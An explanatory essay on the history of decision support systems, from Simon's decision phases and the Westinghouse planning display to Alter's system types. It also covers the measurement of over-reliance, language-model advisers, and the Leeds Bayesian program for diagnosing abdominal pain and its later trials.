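# Decision support systems: their history, how they explain themselves, and why users over-trust them

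## What is a decision support system?

A decision support system (DSS) is a computer system that supplies data, models or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Examples include software that warns a doctor about drug interactions and a spreadsheet model that a finance director uses to compare two loans. A payroll program is not a DSS, because it processes information without anybody making a decision. A thermostat is not one either, because it switches the heating on and off without a person deciding each time.

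Ralph Sprague, an information systems researcher at the University of Hawaii, described an early example from Santa Clara County, California, in his chapter of Fick and Sprague's *Decision Support Systems: Issues and Challenges* (1980). A police sergeant who had to draw up patrol beats displayed a map on a screen, with the calls for service and activity levels in each zone, and tried different boundaries until he was content with the beats. A later experiment applied linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to the same problem, and the solution was less satisfactory than the sergeant's. Sprague gives no figures for that comparison, so it is weak evidence about how sergeants and optimisers compare in general. The example does show the division of work that the field's founders had in mind, with the computer holding the data and redrawing the map while the sergeant judged the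 results.

Researchers never quite agreed on a definition. Sprague complained that the strict one (interactive systems that help people apply data and models to unstructured problems) fitted few existing systems, while the loose one included nearly everything except transaction processing. Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems: Issues and Perspectives*, compared six definitions and settled on one close to the earliest: a computer-based system that supports decisions where full automation is impossible or undesirable. Automation may remain undesirable even after someone finds an algorithm that makes it possible. A hospital, for example, may want a surgeon to decide on an operation however good the software gets.

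### Structured and unstructured decisions

The usual terms for the parts of a decision come from *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), in which the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon divided decision-making into three phases. Intelligence, in the military sense of the word, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing possible courses of action and analysing them. Choice is picking one. The phases don't have to follow a strict order. Someone designing a plan may find a fact missing and go back to searching, and any phase can contain a smaller decision with three phases of its own.

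Simon also put decisions on a scale, from routine ones with a definite procedure, which he called programmed, to nonprogrammed ones so novel or weighty that no procedure fits. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, preferred "structured" and "unstructured" because Simon's terms seemed to describe the computer rather than the problem. They combined his scale with a classification by Robert Anthony of Harvard's business school, who had sorted managers' work by its purpose. In Anthony's terms, strategic planning sets an organisation's objectives and the resources for reaching them, management control makes sure that managers use those resources well, and operational control makes sure that particular tasks get done. The result is a grid of six cells, shown here with some of Gorry and Scott Morton's examples.

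| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Reordering high-volume parts | Analysing budget variances | Siting a factory |
| **Unstructured** | Scheduling jobs on machines | Preparing a budget | Acquiring another company |

Semi-structured decisions, in which one or two of Simon's three phases are unstructured, lie between the two rows. Gorry and Scott Morton thought interactive terminals would be most useful for these decisions.

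The columns matter because each level needs different information. A strategic planner wants broad figures, many of them from outside the company, and can accept approximate ones. A warehouse supervisor constantly needs detailed, accurate, internal figures. Gorry and Scott Morton concluded that the then popular plan of building one "total system" on operational records, and adding up the numbers for senior managers, would serve those managers badly. They also wrote that nearly all the computing done in the name of management had gone into the top left cell, while the decisions with a real effect on a company were mostly in the bottom row. They presented this as an observation from practice and cited no survey.

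### One decision, automated and then not

Stock control can be a fully structured problem. Gorry and Scott Morton take the simple case in which a company can predict demand and delivery times and knows its costs. For example, a hypothetical warehouse sells 20 filters a day, or 7,200 over a 360-day year. Delivery takes five days. Each order costs $50 to place, and keeping one filter on the shelf for a year costs $2.

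The intelligence phase is then a single test: has stock fallen to 100, which is five days' sales? The design phase is a formula, the economic order quantity, which balances the cost of ordering often against the cost of holding a lot:

Q = √(2 × yearly demand × cost per order ÷ yearly holding cost per item)

Q = √(2 × 7,200 × 50 ÷ 2) = 600

The formula gives one answer, so nothing is left to decide in the choice phase. A program can run all three phases and send the order without anyone present.

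Suppose that a competitor across town is closing, and nobody has a rule for predicting the effect on filter sales. The intelligence phase has become unstructured, but the other two phases have not changed. A useful system would let the manager look through past sales, find out what happened the last time a rival shut, and try out some figures. If she settles on 45 a day, the reorder point moves to 225 and the formula gives 900. The arithmetic is as dependable as before, but the result is only as good as her estimate. Gorry and Scott Morton recommend a similar division of labour for problems that are hard to find but easy to solve, with person and machine sharing the search and the computer doing the rest.

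The boundary between the rows moves over time. Reordering stock was once done by well-paid middle managers, whose skill affected profits. By 1971, according to Gorry and Scott Morton, the formula did better than most people on standard items. They expected decisions to keep crossing the boundary but saw no threat to managers, arguing that every solved problem leaves ten more waiting. They gave no evidence for this hope.

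Moore and Chang objected in 1980 that a problem's "structure" depends on who is deciding, since one buyer has a procedure for something another does by feel. Ginzberg and Stohr agree but keep the concept, because for any given decision maker there are two extremes at which support makes no sense. If she is satisfied that a procedure covers the whole decision, a program can replace her. If nobody can specify any data or processing that would help, there is nothing to build. In the second case, Gorry and Scott Morton would still give the manager access to data and a good way of displaying it. Ginzberg and Stohr's reply seems right, if only as a matter of definition, but it also has a practical consequence: how much structure a system can bring depends partly on how much its user will accept.

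### Data, models and dialogue

The standard account of the parts of a decision support system comes from *Building Effective Decision Support Systems*, a 1982 book by Sprague and Eric Carlson. Hugh Watson, Sprague's former collaborator, summarizes these parts as dialogue, data and models in *Revisiting Ralph Sprague's Framework for Developing Decision Support Systems* (2018).

The data part is a database, usually kept apart from the company's operational records because a decision may require outside statistics and personal estimates as well as transactions. The model part is a library of calculations, such as forecasts, simulations and optimisation routines, with software to store, link and run them. The dialogue part covers what the user sees, can do and must already know. *Decision Support Systems Architectures* (Stanciu, 2009) lists the smaller components, including catalogues that define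 each data item and model, and a module that interprets the user's instructions and passes them to the model software.

Watson describes a system of this kind for a bank. Suppose a manager there wants to know how a one-point rise in interest rates would affect next year's profit. She selects the twelve-month planning model and enters the new rate, and the dialogue software turns her entries into instructions for the data and model software. The data software retrieves current deposits and loans, along with the bank's own estimate of future rates, which her figure replaces for this run. The model software then runs the planning model, which Watson describes as a series of accounting equations, one for each line of a financial statement. The equations use figures from the database, results from earlier lines, and forecasts of deposits and loans from a separate long-range model. The results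 go back into the database, and the dialogue software shows the new profit figure beside the old one, after which she runs the model again with half the rise.

A fault in any of the three parts can make the answer misleading. The deposit figures may be out of date, an equation may assume that customers leave their savings where they are when rates go up, or a chart's axis may hide the drop. The profit figure looks equally reliable to her in all three cases. Watson argues that the scheme still holds for present-day business analytics, although the technology has changed almost completely.

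### Where support ends and automation begins

Systems built from the same parts can do very different amounts of the work. In the warehouse example, a system may only show that stock stands at 96. It may calculate that, at the old rate of sales, ordering and storage would cost $1,200 a year with orders of 600 and $1,300 with orders of 900. It may recommend ordering 600, or it may place the order itself at five o'clock unless somebody cancels it.

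The first three were all in use early on. Steven Alter studied 56 systems in the 1970s, and his types, as Watson recounts them, range from "file drawer" systems that only retrieve data, through simulation, to models that suggest an answer. Engineers divide the whole range more finely, using a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes a version in the *Automation* chapter (2003) of its design standard. On the lowest step, the system gives no help. On the next steps, it offers every option, then a few, then one. Above those, it acts if the user approves, then acts unless the user vetoes within a limited time. On the top four steps, it acts without waiting for the user, and the steps differ only in whether and when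 it informs anyone.

A system stops being decision support when it can act without a person's approval unless someone vetoes the action. Suppose a system will order 600 filters at five o'clock unless a manager objects. If she is on the telephone at five, the order goes through without her having made a decision. Her role has become supervising an automatic process. Where uncertainty and risk are high, the FAA sets a stricter limit, advising that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option.

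The line between support and automation is a formal one, though. A clerk who approves 400 orders an hour is on the support side, but has hardly more influence than a colleague who holds a veto. Software can also take over part of a decision lower down the scale. If it cuts forty suppliers to three, no buyer will ever look at the other thirty-seven. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The manager who used to work out order quantities now checks a program's quantities, which takes a different skill.

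### Four outcomes of advice

A system's advice is either right or wrong, and the person using it either accepts or rejects it. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. The FAA uses the related terms misuse (relying on a tool too heavily) and disuse (switching it off), but these describe how people treat a tool in general, while over-reliance and under-reliance can be counted case by case. Here is a count for 100 invented cases, in which the system is right 80 times.

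| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 72 | 12 (over-reliance) | 84 |
| **Rejected** | 8 (under-reliance) | 8 | 16 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, this person is right in 72 + 8 = 80 cases. The system alone would also have been right in 80, so her eight correct rejections only make up for her eight mistaken ones. With more than two options she may do worse, because she can correctly reject a bad recommendation and still choose another wrong option.

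We can learn very little from the acceptance rate alone. A second person might also accept 84 pieces of advice, but these would be all 80 of the right ones and only 4 of the wrong ones. On the same assumption, she would be right 96 times out of 100.

The rate of over-reliance also depends on which cases it is measured against. The 12 cases of over-reliance are 12% of all cases, 14% of the advice she accepted and 60% of the advice that was wrong. The last figure measures how often she fails to stop an error, and it can be high even when the system is rarely wrong and there are few bad outcomes.

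The system may not have caused all 12, either. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. But a manager who would have ordered too many filters anyway, and is then advised to order too many, is counted in the same cell of the table even though the advice didn't influence the decision. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to find out what people decide unaided, either by recording their answers before they see the advice or by giving the same cases to a group that gets no advice.

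## How did decision support develop after 1970?

Histories of decision support usually start at Westinghouse, an American manufacturer. In the mid-1960s Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, built a system there for the managers who planned monthly production of washing machines and dryers. In *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Daniel Power treats this experiment as a turning point, although other researchers were already studying computer models as an aid to planning.

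### The laundry plan at Westinghouse

Scott Morton was arguing against his own professor, John Dearden. In *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* (2007), he recalled being Dearden's teaching assistant in about 1964, when Dearden published an article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Scott Morton said it argued that managers could not, would not and should not use computers for any management purpose. He was summarizing an opponent's article four decades later, and he did not name it. Dearden evidently stayed with the subject, because the same journal published his *Myth of Real-Time Management Information* in 1966.

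Scepticism was reasonable at the time. The historian Thomas Haigh describes how corporate "systems men", specialists in office procedures, spent the 1960s promoting a "totally integrated" information system that would tell executives about every part of their firm, but nobody managed to build one. The systems men also hoped that control of the computer would raise their own status by bringing them closer to top management. In a 1959 survey by their association, about 80% of their departments looked after procedures manuals, printed forms and clerical routines.

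Scott Morton tried something much smaller, taking one monthly decision that involved a division's production manager, marketing manager and president. They had to settle how many machines of each model and colour to sell, make and keep in stock. Scott Morton and Stephens (1968) explain in *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process* that the managers were balancing expected demand, sales promotions, existing stock and factory capacity, and that figures that looked right for each model could add up to an unreasonable total.

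Westinghouse received the display in the spring of 1966 and connected it by telephone line to a pair of Univac mainframes. Managers pointed at items on the screen with a light pen, a stylus whose position the computer could detect. The system drew graphs of past sales, production and stock, along with a computer forecast of sales. The managers then changed the planned figures and saw the consequences, usually within ten seconds. The data were at least a week old, but managers making a monthly plan needed quick answers much more than fresh figures.

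Scott Morton (1970), in *Program Management and Interactive Management Decision Systems*, describes a hypothetical meeting. The sales manager says he can sell 100,000 units in the last quarter. The production manager, who would have to pay overtime to make that many, calls up the same quarter for the previous three years and finds that sales never passed 75,000. If the sales manager still insists, the others may agree, but everyone now knows that the estimate is his and that it exceeds recent sales for that quarter.

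According to Scott Morton, after six months the three managers had cut their meetings on the plan from five full days to about half a day. (He does not name the company in this paper, but cites his book on the Westinghouse experiment.) The managers were using the same data as before, so extra information cannot explain the change. The graphs and quick recalculation are more likely causes. Scott Morton and Stephens report that the managers tried many more solutions than before and spent less time arguing about what each one would do. The managers also seemed to have less need for a staff analyst to interpret the figures and mediate between departments.

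Shorter meetings do not show that the plans improved, however. Neither paper gives figures for stock, costs or profit before and after, and no second division kept using the old method for comparison. The designers were also assessing their own system. The evidence better supports Scott Morton's 1970 description of his specific findings as tentative than his 2007 statement that the research had clearly established a major benefit.

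The project was also a way to find out which parts of the managers' work a program could do. The computer could log every display the managers called up and every change they made, while a tape recorder captured their conversation. Analysts could then replay the session and look for rules that the managers followed but had never stated. Scott Morton hoped to turn those rules into simple programs that would do some of the initial sifting and that a successor could use if a manager left.

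### Why "support"?

Scott Morton first called his invention a "management decision system". He said he dropped the name because two of his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John Little and Glen Urban, had started a company called Management Decision Systems, and because he wanted a term that covered everybody who makes decisions. In August 1968, Scott Morton and Stephens urged systems departments to develop "decision-support systems", although Power dates the first use of the term to Gorry and Scott Morton's 1971 article. Eom's *Longitudinal Author Cocitation Mapping* (2016) lists thirteen competing names from the 1960s and 1970s, including "decision calculus" and "man–machine planning systems".

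The new name also reflected a view about what computers were for. Scott Morton wrote in 1970 that ordinary information systems were mostly meant to make a task cheaper, while a decision system was meant to improve the decision. In his 1979 paper *Decision Support Systems: Emerging Tools for Planning*, he added that for a large class of problems a manager and a computer together would decide better than either alone. He used chess as an example. A program designed to replace the player could beat only poor opponents at that time. A program designed to support the player could look up grandmasters' opening moves and calculate the best move in the endgame, when few pieces remain. In the middle game, it could point out objections to a move the player had in mind or suggest several moves for the player to judge.

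Eighteen years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The chess example relied on the programs being poor players, so it is now a weaker argument for support. It still describes well how support may take a different form at each stage of one problem.

By then Scott Morton had written a textbook with Peter Keen, *Decision Support Systems: An Organizational Perspective* (1978). Power credits it as the first broad treatment of the subject from a behavioural perspective, covering how organisations adopt such systems as well as how programmers build them. Scott Morton's 1979 paper summarises how he and Keen had distinguished decision support from ordinary data processing. Designers had to be able to analyse decisions, and they had to keep changing the system as the managers' understanding of the problem grew. Elaborate formal models were often of limited use on poorly understood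 problems, where rules of thumb might help more. The technology had to be flexible and immediately accessible, often with graphs.

The editors' introduction to Fick and Sprague turns the second of these points into a working method. Managers facing a complex problem generally cannot say in advance what they want from a system, and designers cannot work it out from any theory of organisations. The designer should therefore pick a small but important part of the problem, build a complete system for it, let people use it for a short time, and then change it or stop. The introduction also warns that when a system works well for one task, people may focus on that task so much that they neglect those the computer does not cover.

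### Alter's seven types

Alter's study of 56 systems, published as a book in 1980, described what people had actually built. He sorted the systems into seven types by the main operation each performed. The table follows Power's account of these types, with invented examples from a laundry-equipment division.

| Type | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **File drawer system** | Individual items of data | This week's stock of one model |
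| **Data analysis system** | Tools for manipulating data | Sales of white and coloured machines, compared by month |
| **Analysis information system** | Several databases and small models | Sales, stock and dealers' orders, with a simple forecast |
| **Accounting or financial model** | The calculated consequences of an action | The cost of a second shift |
| **Representational model** | Consequences estimated by simulation | Likely sales after a price cut |
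| **Optimisation model** | The best solution within given limits | The cheapest plan that meets all orders |
| **Suggestion model** | A specific suggested decision | "Make 4,000 of the basic model in May" |

As the last row shows, computers were already producing specific recommendations in the 1970s, so machines that tell their users what to do predate the machine-learning era. But Alter's suggestion models worked on fairly structured or well-understood tasks, where somebody already knew the steps.

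### What later systems let people do

Power divides the decision support systems built since 1970 into five categories by their main component: models, data, communications, documents or knowledge.

The model-driven branch grew first. The Interactive Financial Planning System (IFPS), which Gerald Wagner and his students at the University of Texas developed in the late 1970s, was the first commercial tool for building such systems. In a financial modelling language like IFPS, the user describes a plan as a set of relationships between quantities. Suppose a washing machine sells for $200 and costs $150 to make, and the factory has fixed costs of $3 million a quarter. At 75,000 machines, the profit is $750,000. If the user changes the sales figure to 100,000, the program recalculates everything that depends on it, and the profit becomes $2 million. Sales have risen by a third and profit has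 well over doubled, which is hard to guess without doing the sum.

Most managers did not run these tools themselves. Scott Morton wrote in 1979 that it was often much more sensible for a "chauffeur" to operate the system for a manager, and Sprague expected most users to need or want a similar go-between. Spreadsheets let managers type in their own figures and formulas. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston devised the spreadsheet VisiCalc in 1978 for personal computers, which were far cheaper than the $50,000 that Scott Morton had quoted for a suitable display in 1969. By 1987 managers could also buy an add-in for Microsoft Excel that searched for the best solution, which brought the optimisation models in Alter's table into ordinary offices. The disadvantage of working without a chauffeur is that nobody else has to look at the formulas.

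Executive information systems took less effort to use. In 1979 John Rockart developed the idea of showing senior managers the few measures most critical to their success. Lockheed-Georgia, an aircraft manufacturer, had started building such a system the previous autumn. In the first systems, analysts designed a fixed set of screens and kept them up to date, and the executive read them. The analysts therefore decided what deserved the executive's attention, and an executive who read only the screens might never learn of a problem that the analysts had not thought to measure.

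Group decision support systems were designed for meetings. In the mid-1980s the University of Arizona built a room with a U-shaped table and 16 computer workstations. In 1987 Gerardine DeSanctis and Brent Gallupe distinguished two levels of group system. The basic level helped people communicate, with a large shared screen, voting, and a way to submit ideas anonymously. The advanced level added planning and modelling tools. The three managers at Westinghouse had already shared a screen and a model in 1966, but everyone could see whose estimate was whose. Anonymous input may draw out a junior employee's doubts, but it loses the personal commitment that Scott Morton counted among his system's benefits.

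The data-driven branch became the largest. American Airlines had a system for analysing its data by 1974, and in 1985 Procter & Gamble set out to link its sales information with data from shop scanners. From about 1990 companies built data warehouses, large databases specifically for people making decisions. Wal-Mart's grew from more than 5 terabytes in 1995 to more than 24 in 1997. Online analytical processing software grouped and totalled such data along several dimensions, so a manager could go from national sales to one region, then to one shop and one product. Howard Dresner of the consultancy Gartner promoted the term "business intelligence" from 1989, and it became the general name for this kind of work.

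In 1979, Scott Morton had recommended nearly the opposite, a database that contained what one decision required rather than "masses of data". The warehouse's advantage is that people can use it to answer questions its builders didn't anticipate. But they still have to work out which questions are worth asking, which was the first step in Scott Morton's method.

Document-driven systems, which help people find reports, policies and minutes, made little progress until the web arrived. Jane Fedorowicz estimated in 1996 that managers could access only 5 to 10% of their companies' stored documents when making decisions. Knowledge-driven systems recommend actions. Power includes in this category Alter's suggestion models and the expert systems that researchers developed for medicine and other specialist fields.

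### Did it matter in practice?

The field had critics from early on. In 1980 Sprague reminded his colleagues that enthusiasm for management information systems had ended in disenchantment, and he feared that "DSS" was becoming another buzz word. Two years later Thomas Naylor wrote that decision support existed "primarily in the minds of academic visionaries" and had no formal conceptual framework. Robert Blanning replied that whether the field survived or soon disappeared would depend on whether it was a response to real changes in how companies process information. Eom, who reports the exchange, found 3,602 articles on the subject from 1969 to 2012. The field therefore survived, at least among academics, but the number of articles is weak evidence of whether managers benefited.

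For *A Descriptive Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research Between 1990 and 2003*, Arnott, Pervan and Dodson (2005) coded 926 articles from 14 journals and concluded that the research had "relatively low professional relevance". This may be partly because only 80 of the articles, or about 9%, dealt mainly with executive information systems, data warehouses or business intelligence, which companies had been installing throughout the period. Only 11 of those 80 were about data warehouses. Almost two-thirds of all the articles were about small personal systems or group systems. The number of articles also fell, from about 79 a year in the late 1990s to about 43 a year in 2000–2003.

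More fundamentally, Arnott and colleagues objected that researchers still relied on Simon's phases of intelligence, design and choice, although management studies had repeatedly found that people don't decide this way. They also found no convincing evidence that following the phases improves decisions. Simon's terms are still useful for describing which part of a decision a system supports, but designers have no good reason to make users follow the phases in order.

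Low relevance in journals does not show that the systems themselves were failing. Writing about practice in 2007, Scott Morton said that companies still "rarely used" such systems "effectively", although good ideas had existed since the early 1970s and affordable technology since the 1980s. He also said that some firms could not exist without them. He offered no survey for either statement, and the first depends heavily on the word "effectively", since spreadsheets were everywhere by then. He thought companies lagged because people are slow to change their routines. He compared decision support with Japanese production methods, which American carmakers had known about for over 30 years before they adopted them.

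Meanwhile, the term "decision support" was going out of use. Philips-Wren, Daly and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Review of Decision Support Systems Foundational Articles*, point out that the decision support group at a large information systems conference ran nine sessions that year, all with either "analytics" or "big data" in their titles. Four specialists, the paper's own authors, also rated 30 articles from 1977 to 1991 for their relevance to current and future research. They judged ten highly relevant and six of little or no relevance. These totals deserve caution because the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.145, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

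### From calculated options to written advice

Scott Morton and Stephens called their 1968 system "reactive" because it only answered the managers' questions. They looked forward to an "intelligent" system that would follow a manager's work and suggest alternatives. Machine learning and language models have brought such a system much closer.

A machine-learning score is a number that a program calculates with a formula it has fitted to past cases. In the planning models described above, a person wrote the equations. Here a person chooses the general form and the program finds the weights. For example, an invented model might estimate the chance that a washing machine will sell out this month:

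z = 2 − weeks of stock + 1.5 × promotion

chance of selling out = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

"Promotion" is 1 if the company plans one and 0 if it does not. With three weeks of stock and no promotion, z is −1 and the chance is 27%. With a promotion, z is 0.5 and the chance is 62%. The program uses the weights 2, −1 and 1.5 because they fitted earlier months best. This model is small enough to check by hand, but many real ones have too many weights. Either way, the manager gets a probability and still has to decide whether 62% justifies making more machines.

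A language-model adviser can do that part as well. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating text piece by piece. Suppose the marketing manager gives it the sales history and asks what to do in October. It may recommend making 4,000 extra white machines, because the promotion starts on the 10th and stocks are low. She needs no chauffeur or modelling language. She can also mention a rumour about a competitor in ordinary words, which the old database had no column for.

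At Westinghouse, the managers thought of the alternatives and the computer worked out the results. Now the computer can propose a plan for the manager to check. She can ask for other options but doesn't have to, and after reading one persuasive paragraph she may compare fewer plans than the Westinghouse managers did with a light pen.

The proposal may also be harder to check than a spreadsheet, where she could click on a profit figure and see its formula. A language-model adviser may have obtained the 4,000 by running a forecasting program on the company's data, or it may have generated the number in the same way as the words around it, and the reply can read the same in both cases. The explanation after "because" is also generated text and may not describe how the system arrived at its recommendation.

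The range of questions has changed even more than the form of the answers. Alter's suggestion models handled only well-understood tasks. A language model will recommend whether to buy another company as readily as how many filters to reorder, even though nobody has a procedure for deciding the first. Power ended his history, which runs to about 2007, by predicting that knowledge-driven systems would give better advice and cover broader domains. Language models clearly cover broader domains, but their good prose isn't evidence of better advice, because a model can write just as fluently when the forecast behind its advice is wrong.

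## Why did early medical systems go largely unused?

Computers could advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment by the 1970s, but few doctors consulted them. The first problem in clinical decision support (decision support used in medical care) was therefore neglect rather than over-trust. Poor advice only partly explains this, since doctors made little use of even the two or more programs that did at least as well as experienced doctors in careful tests.

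One early medical system was a program for acute abdominal pain, which the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues developed in Leeds, England. Researchers went on testing programs of this type for almost two decades, and their results are hard to reconcile.

### How the Leeds program reached a diagnosis

Sudden abdominal pain may be caused by appendicitis and require an operation within hours, or it may go away without anyone finding the cause. Doctors mostly have to tell the two apart from the patient's account and a physical examination. The Leeds program took these findings from a form and calculated a probability for each of seven common conditions. As Hasman explains in the 1999 commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the program used Bayes' rule, with probabilities from the records of real patients.

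Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form, the calculation gives each disease a score:

score = frequency of the disease × chance of finding 1 in that disease × chance of finding 2 in that disease × …

Dividing a disease's score by the total for all the diseases gives its probability.

In the first Leeds trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no cause. Out of 1,000 such patients, 280 would have appendicitis and 490 would have non-specific pain. For brevity, this example considers only these two groups, so the initial probability of appendicitis is 280 ÷ 770, or 36%.

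Now suppose that 80% of the appendicitis patients and 20% of the others (both invented figures) have pain in the lower right of the abdomen. That makes 224 and 98 patients, so the probability of appendicitis rises to 224 ÷ 322, or 70%. Suppose also that tenderness in the same place has the same two percentages. Multiplying again leaves 179 and 20 patients, and the probability rises to 90%.

The second multiplication is correct only if the two findings are independent within each disease. Among patients with appendicitis, for example, those with pain on the lower right must be no more likely than the rest to be tender there. But people tend to be tender where it hurts. If the two findings always occurred together, the tenderness would add no information and the probability should stay at 70%, so a program that multiplied again would be counting the same evidence twice.

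| Relation between the findings | Appendicitis, both findings | Non-specific pain, both findings | True probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 179 | 20 | 90% |
| **Partly overlapping** | 202 | 49 | 80% |
| **Always together** | 224 | 98 | 70% |

The middle row assumes that, among patients with pain on the lower right, 90% of those with appendicitis and 50% of those without it are also tender there. The simple calculation gives 90% in all three situations. It ranks appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis each time, which may well be right, but a surgeon who wanted to be 85% sure before operating would go ahead when she should have waited.

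### The first trial

In 1971 the Leeds team ran the program on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain at the city's General Infirmary. A registrar, a surgeon still in specialist training, examined each patient, and the team entered his findings into the computer. They later compared the program's most probable diagnosis and the doctors' diagnoses with the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation. The team did not show the output to the treating doctors, because it might have biased their care.

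The program was right in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, although he often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, compared with 75 for the senior doctors. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis 6 times, compared with 27 times for the doctors. The team counted ten cases as failures because the program could not have got them right. Eight of these patients had conditions outside its list, and the doctors could not agree on the findings for the other two.

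Withholding the output from doctors made the trial a clean test of accuracy. But no doctor had to decide whether to accept the advice, so the trial could not measure how giving doctors the advice would affect patients. The setting also favoured the system, since its designers worked at the hospital and a research assistant, rather than a busy doctor, typed in the data.

Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, investigated where the program's advantage came from. They ran it on 472 patients, once using symptom frequencies from 600 real cases and once using six doctors' estimates of those frequencies. The program did significantly better than unaided doctors when it used the real frequencies, but Hasman reports that its performance fell significantly when it used the estimates. The records were therefore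 at least as important as the formula, and part of the doctors' difficulty was that they did not know how often each disease produces each symptom.

The doctors' own diagnoses also improved while they were using the computer. In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) tested a simpler version of the system with staff who had not used the original. Over the first five months, the accuracy of the doctors' unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84%, but it fell back towards the old level when the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback. The doctors had evidently not learned a lasting skill. They may have been taking more care while the computer was checking their answers.

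### Eight hospitals

The largest trial covered eight hospitals, over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared a baseline period with a later one in which the doctors had the program on a small computer. The first doctor to see each patient diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly in the baseline period and 65.3% in the later one. Among patients with appendicitis, the proportion whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing requiring emergency surgery fell by almost half. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

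Along with the computer, the doctors received a structured form listing what to ask and examine, and some also got regular reports on their own accuracy. Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into groups to separate the effects of the three.

| What the doctors had | Correct first diagnoses |
|---|---|
| **Nothing new (baseline)** | 45.7% |
| **Form** | 56.7% |
| **Form and computer** | 64.8% |
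| **Form, computer and reports on accuracy** | 68% or more at every hospital |

Of the 19 points gained with the form and the computer, 11 came with the form alone, which could have been an ordinary sheet of paper. Another part of the overall gain came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. At baseline the first doctor gave no diagnosis in 14% of cases, which counted as an error, and this later fell to 2%.

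This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the improvement may also have come from doctors knowing they were being studied. Adams and colleagues argue that the staggered design in those four hospitals corrected for this. Still, Wilson found that accuracy fell when feedback stopped, which is a reason to doubt that the gains would have outlasted the project.

### Why did the program do worse elsewhere?

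Three years later, Sutton (1989) reported on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*. A Bayesian program for abdominal pain diagnosed 48 to 59% of them correctly, depending on the hospital, and an amended version 56 to 62%. The doctors diagnosed 65% correctly. Sutton concluded that such systems had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

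The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Adams and colleagues assessed doctors before and after they received a package of help, while Sutton compared programs with doctors. A form can make a doctor ask questions she would otherwise skip, which can improve her diagnoses even if the computer is no better than she is. In the eight-hospital trial, the program was 68.2% accurate in the cases where doctors used it, only slightly more accurate than the doctors who had access to it.

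That still leaves a drop from 92% in Leeds to 68% in the eight hospitals and under 60% in Scotland. Hasman identifies referral policy as one cause, because it affects how common each disease is among the patients who arrive. In the baseline figures from Adams and colleagues, non-specific pain made up 51% of cases at Leeds General Infirmary and 67% at Whipps Cross in London. If we put 67% into the worked example, with an invented 10% for appendicitis, the same two findings give a 70% probability of appendicitis instead of 90%. A program that kept the Leeds frequencies would therefore overstate the danger. By 1986 the software used data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries, so it no longer depended on one city, but the data might still not have matched the patients at any particular hospital.

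The other cause Hasman gives is that doctors in different places meant different things by the same terms. If doctors at one hospital record "tender" for mild discomfort and doctors at another record it only when the patient flinches, the 80% and 20% in the example are wrong for at least one hospital. The Leeds team had checked for this in Leeds and dropped findings that doctors interpreted too differently. Elsewhere, doctors needed training before they could use the program safely. Adams and colleagues add that the original study used findings from registrars, while theirs relied on more junior doctors.

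The evidence on structured forms is also mixed. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance in Patients with Acute Abdominal Pain* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) reports that doctors using a structured form at Mora Hospital in Sweden made a correct preliminary diagnosis in 54% of 3,073 cases, compared with 58% in an earlier baseline group of 790 patients. A form alone evidently does not improve diagnosis everywhere. The British doctors may have gained more because their form was part of a project that included training and people who followed up the results.

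The British package probably did help junior doctors, with much of the gain coming from the form and the checking. Outside Leeds, the calculation itself was not reliably better than a doctor. Sutton's accuracy figures do not fully support his conclusion, however, because a program that is right less often than a doctor can still be useful if it is right in some of the cases the doctor gets wrong. Testing this would require giving doctors the program's advice and counting the errors it corrected and caused.

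### Five minutes per patient

Even in the 1986 trial, doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of the cases in which the organisers encouraged them to. Research assistants ran it in another 29.6%. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, 30% said the program took too much time when they were busy, although nearly all wanted it to be more widely available.

According to Hasman, the desktop version took five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients. He thinks this and the program's narrow subject are probably why doctors never used it on a large scale. Attempts to widen the subject, for example to gynaecological disorders, made the program less accurate.

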